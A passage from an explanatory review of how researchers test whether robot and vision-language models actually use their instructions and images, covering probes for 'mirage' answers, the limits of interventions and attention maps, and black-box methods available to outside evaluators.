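| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
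| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |

As in *LangForce*, models given no instruction did much better on the Object tasks, where the scene reveals the task, than on the Goal tasks. Grant and colleagues conclude that the instruction matters when the scene is ambiguous, and that otherwise the scene determines the movement.

This describes OpenVLA-OFT well, but π0.5's successes on the Object tasks fell by almost two thirds when it was given no instruction. That fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the instruction often determines where π0.5 moves the arm.

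Testers should change an instruction as well as remove it, because removal alone can make a model seem to follow language more closely than it does. SmolVLA completed no Object tasks in 500 runs with an empty instruction, compared with 89.2% success with the correct one. But when Zhang and colleagues requested a different object, it mostly carried on with the scene's usual task. One explanation is that SmolVLA needs a familiar instruction to work normally but often does the same task whichever one it gets. The two tests may also have used different trained versions of the model.

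Probes could identify which kind of instruction a model had received, such as a correct, empty or negated one, with over 99% accuracy. But when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, the arm did it in 29 of 30 runs, even though the network contained enough information to recognise the negated instruction.

### Detecting answers that ignore the image

Asadi and colleagues suggested using probes to detect when a model answers a visual question without relying on the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried this with two vision-language models, Ovis2.5-2B and the larger Qwen3-32B-VL. They wanted to detect such answers even when the model had received the image.

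Nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model used the image, so the researchers asked each question with and without it. They labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words when the image was missing, and "non-mirage-like" if the model instead said it couldn't answer. They discarded the remaining cases as ambiguous.

The wording of a question could also reveal its label. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times and looked for questions where one phrasing led to a mirage-like answer and another did not. This gave them pairs with the same image and nearly the same question. They trained probes on the pairs and also trained a simple classifier that used only the words of the answer.

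| Model and questions | Probe, activations with the image | Probe, change caused by the image | Classifier, words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, radiology | 75.0% | 97.4% | 61.9% |
| Ovis, all three benchmarks | 72.2% | 91.8% | 64.9% |
| Qwen, radiology | 72.0% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, all three benchmarks | 61.2% | 77.4% | 52.2% |

The probes' test sets contained equal numbers of both labels, so guessing would score 50%. The probes beat the words-only classifier, which suggests that the activations contain something beyond the wording. When the researchers trained on all labelled answers instead of matched pairs, the words-only classifier scored 72.8% for Qwen on all three benchmarks, while the probe on activations with the image scored only 59.0%. Without matched pairs, a tester could easily have mistaken a probe that detects wording for one that detects mirages.

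The probe on the change caused by the image is less impressive than its accuracy suggests. It uses activations from a run without the image, and the label depends partly on the model's answer without the image, which gives the probe an advantage that the words-only classifier didn't have.

The labels may also be wrong. A model may use the image to answer that a banana is yellow, but if it would give the same answer without the image, this method would label the answer mirage-like. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are approximate and that their result is only a correlation. They did not test whether changing the activations would change the answers.

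They also suggest that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from the text alone, or it may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answer from that. To measure how much the text helps, they calculate

PHI = log p(a | Q) − log p(a | "What is the answer?")

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer a, and Q is the full question without its image. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so with natural logarithms the question typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable. On radiology questions, the average was −0.41, which means that the text made the correct answer less probable. Since the text gave no help there, the researchers suspect that those mirages came from imagined images. They present this as a hypothesis. Low PHI can also mean that the text led the model towards a wrong answer, with no imagined image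 involved.

### Where internal evidence can mislead

An intervention can put a network into a state it would never enter by itself, and its behaviour in that state may show little about how it normally works. Grant and colleagues measured how far their transplanted activations in π0.5 were from natural ones. At one of the two layers, only 0.4% of the transplanted activations fell within the range that covered 95% of natural activations.

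The researchers controlled for this by adding random activations of the same size, which were at least as unnatural. These disrupted the robot, but the task that supplied the source instruction or recording prevailed only about half the time, as expected by chance. The control shows that the content of the transplanted activations mattered, but not that the network would ever produce such a combination of activations and scene in ordinary use.

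Attention alone is weak evidence that a robot acts on what it sees. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct route in π0.5, its reaches more than doubled, but attention from the action tokens to the moved object hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, attention from the object's name to the object was 4.5 times the average, but the arm reached it in only two of 200 runs. A developer who presents an attention map as proof still needs an intervention to test the claim.

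An intervention with no effect is also hard to interpret, because several parts of a network may carry the same information. Grant and colleagues switched off individual features linked to particular concepts. Depending on the model, this had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task. The features may have been irrelevant, or other features may have compensated for their loss.

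Findings from one model may not apply to another, even a closely related one. π0 and π0.5 started from the same vision-language model and received the same LIBERO training. Blocking the direct route stopped π0.5 from moving the arm to the old place in many runs, but π0 still went there in 198 of 200. Zhang and colleagues studied these routes in only two models, with one simulated arm, so a company that cites their result for its own robot would have to repeat the experiment.

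### What an evaluator without access can do

All of these internal experiments required researchers to read activations or change the model's computation. Developers of closed models rarely allow outsiders to do either and usually provide only the model's text or movements, though outside evaluators can still do a good deal without this access.

To compare scene recall, instruction recall and visual grounding, an evaluator only needs to control the scene and the instruction and record where the gripper first closes. The evaluator should find out where objects stood in training, then choose scenes in which the arm would go to a different place under each explanation. If the developer won't disclose the training positions, the evaluator can look for places where the gripper keeps closing when nothing is there.

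In a separate set of scenes where the old places were left empty, π0-FAST reached 80% of objects that Zhang and colleagues had moved by less than 20 centimetres, but only 3% of those moved by more than 30. The researchers suggest that a nearby object can enter the gripper camera's view, so the arm corrects its path even though the model never located the named object. An evaluator who moves the mug by only a hand's width could mistake this correction for visual grounding.

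The evaluator can also try to weaken instruction recall by rewording the instruction, without changing the model's internals. "Bring the white thing with a handle" uses no object name from training, so it is less likely to trigger a remembered position. If the robot reaches the moved mug more often with this wording than with "fetch the mug", it probably can locate the mug and was being led to the remembered position by the familiar wording. If it reaches the mug less often, the evaluator learns little, because the robot may not understand the new wording.

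For visual questions, the evaluator can copy Ben-Levi and colleagues' labelling method, since it requires only the model's answers with and without the image. Rephrasing each question several times would show whether the result depends on the wording.

Finally, the evaluator can ask the developer to run an internal test. They should agree beforehand on what to block, what each explanation predicts, which scenes to use, and how to count the results. The developer should then report the main result alongside that of a random intervention of the same size. If the developer refuses, the evaluator can still report in how many runs the robot returned to the mug's old place, without claiming that it failed to see the mug.
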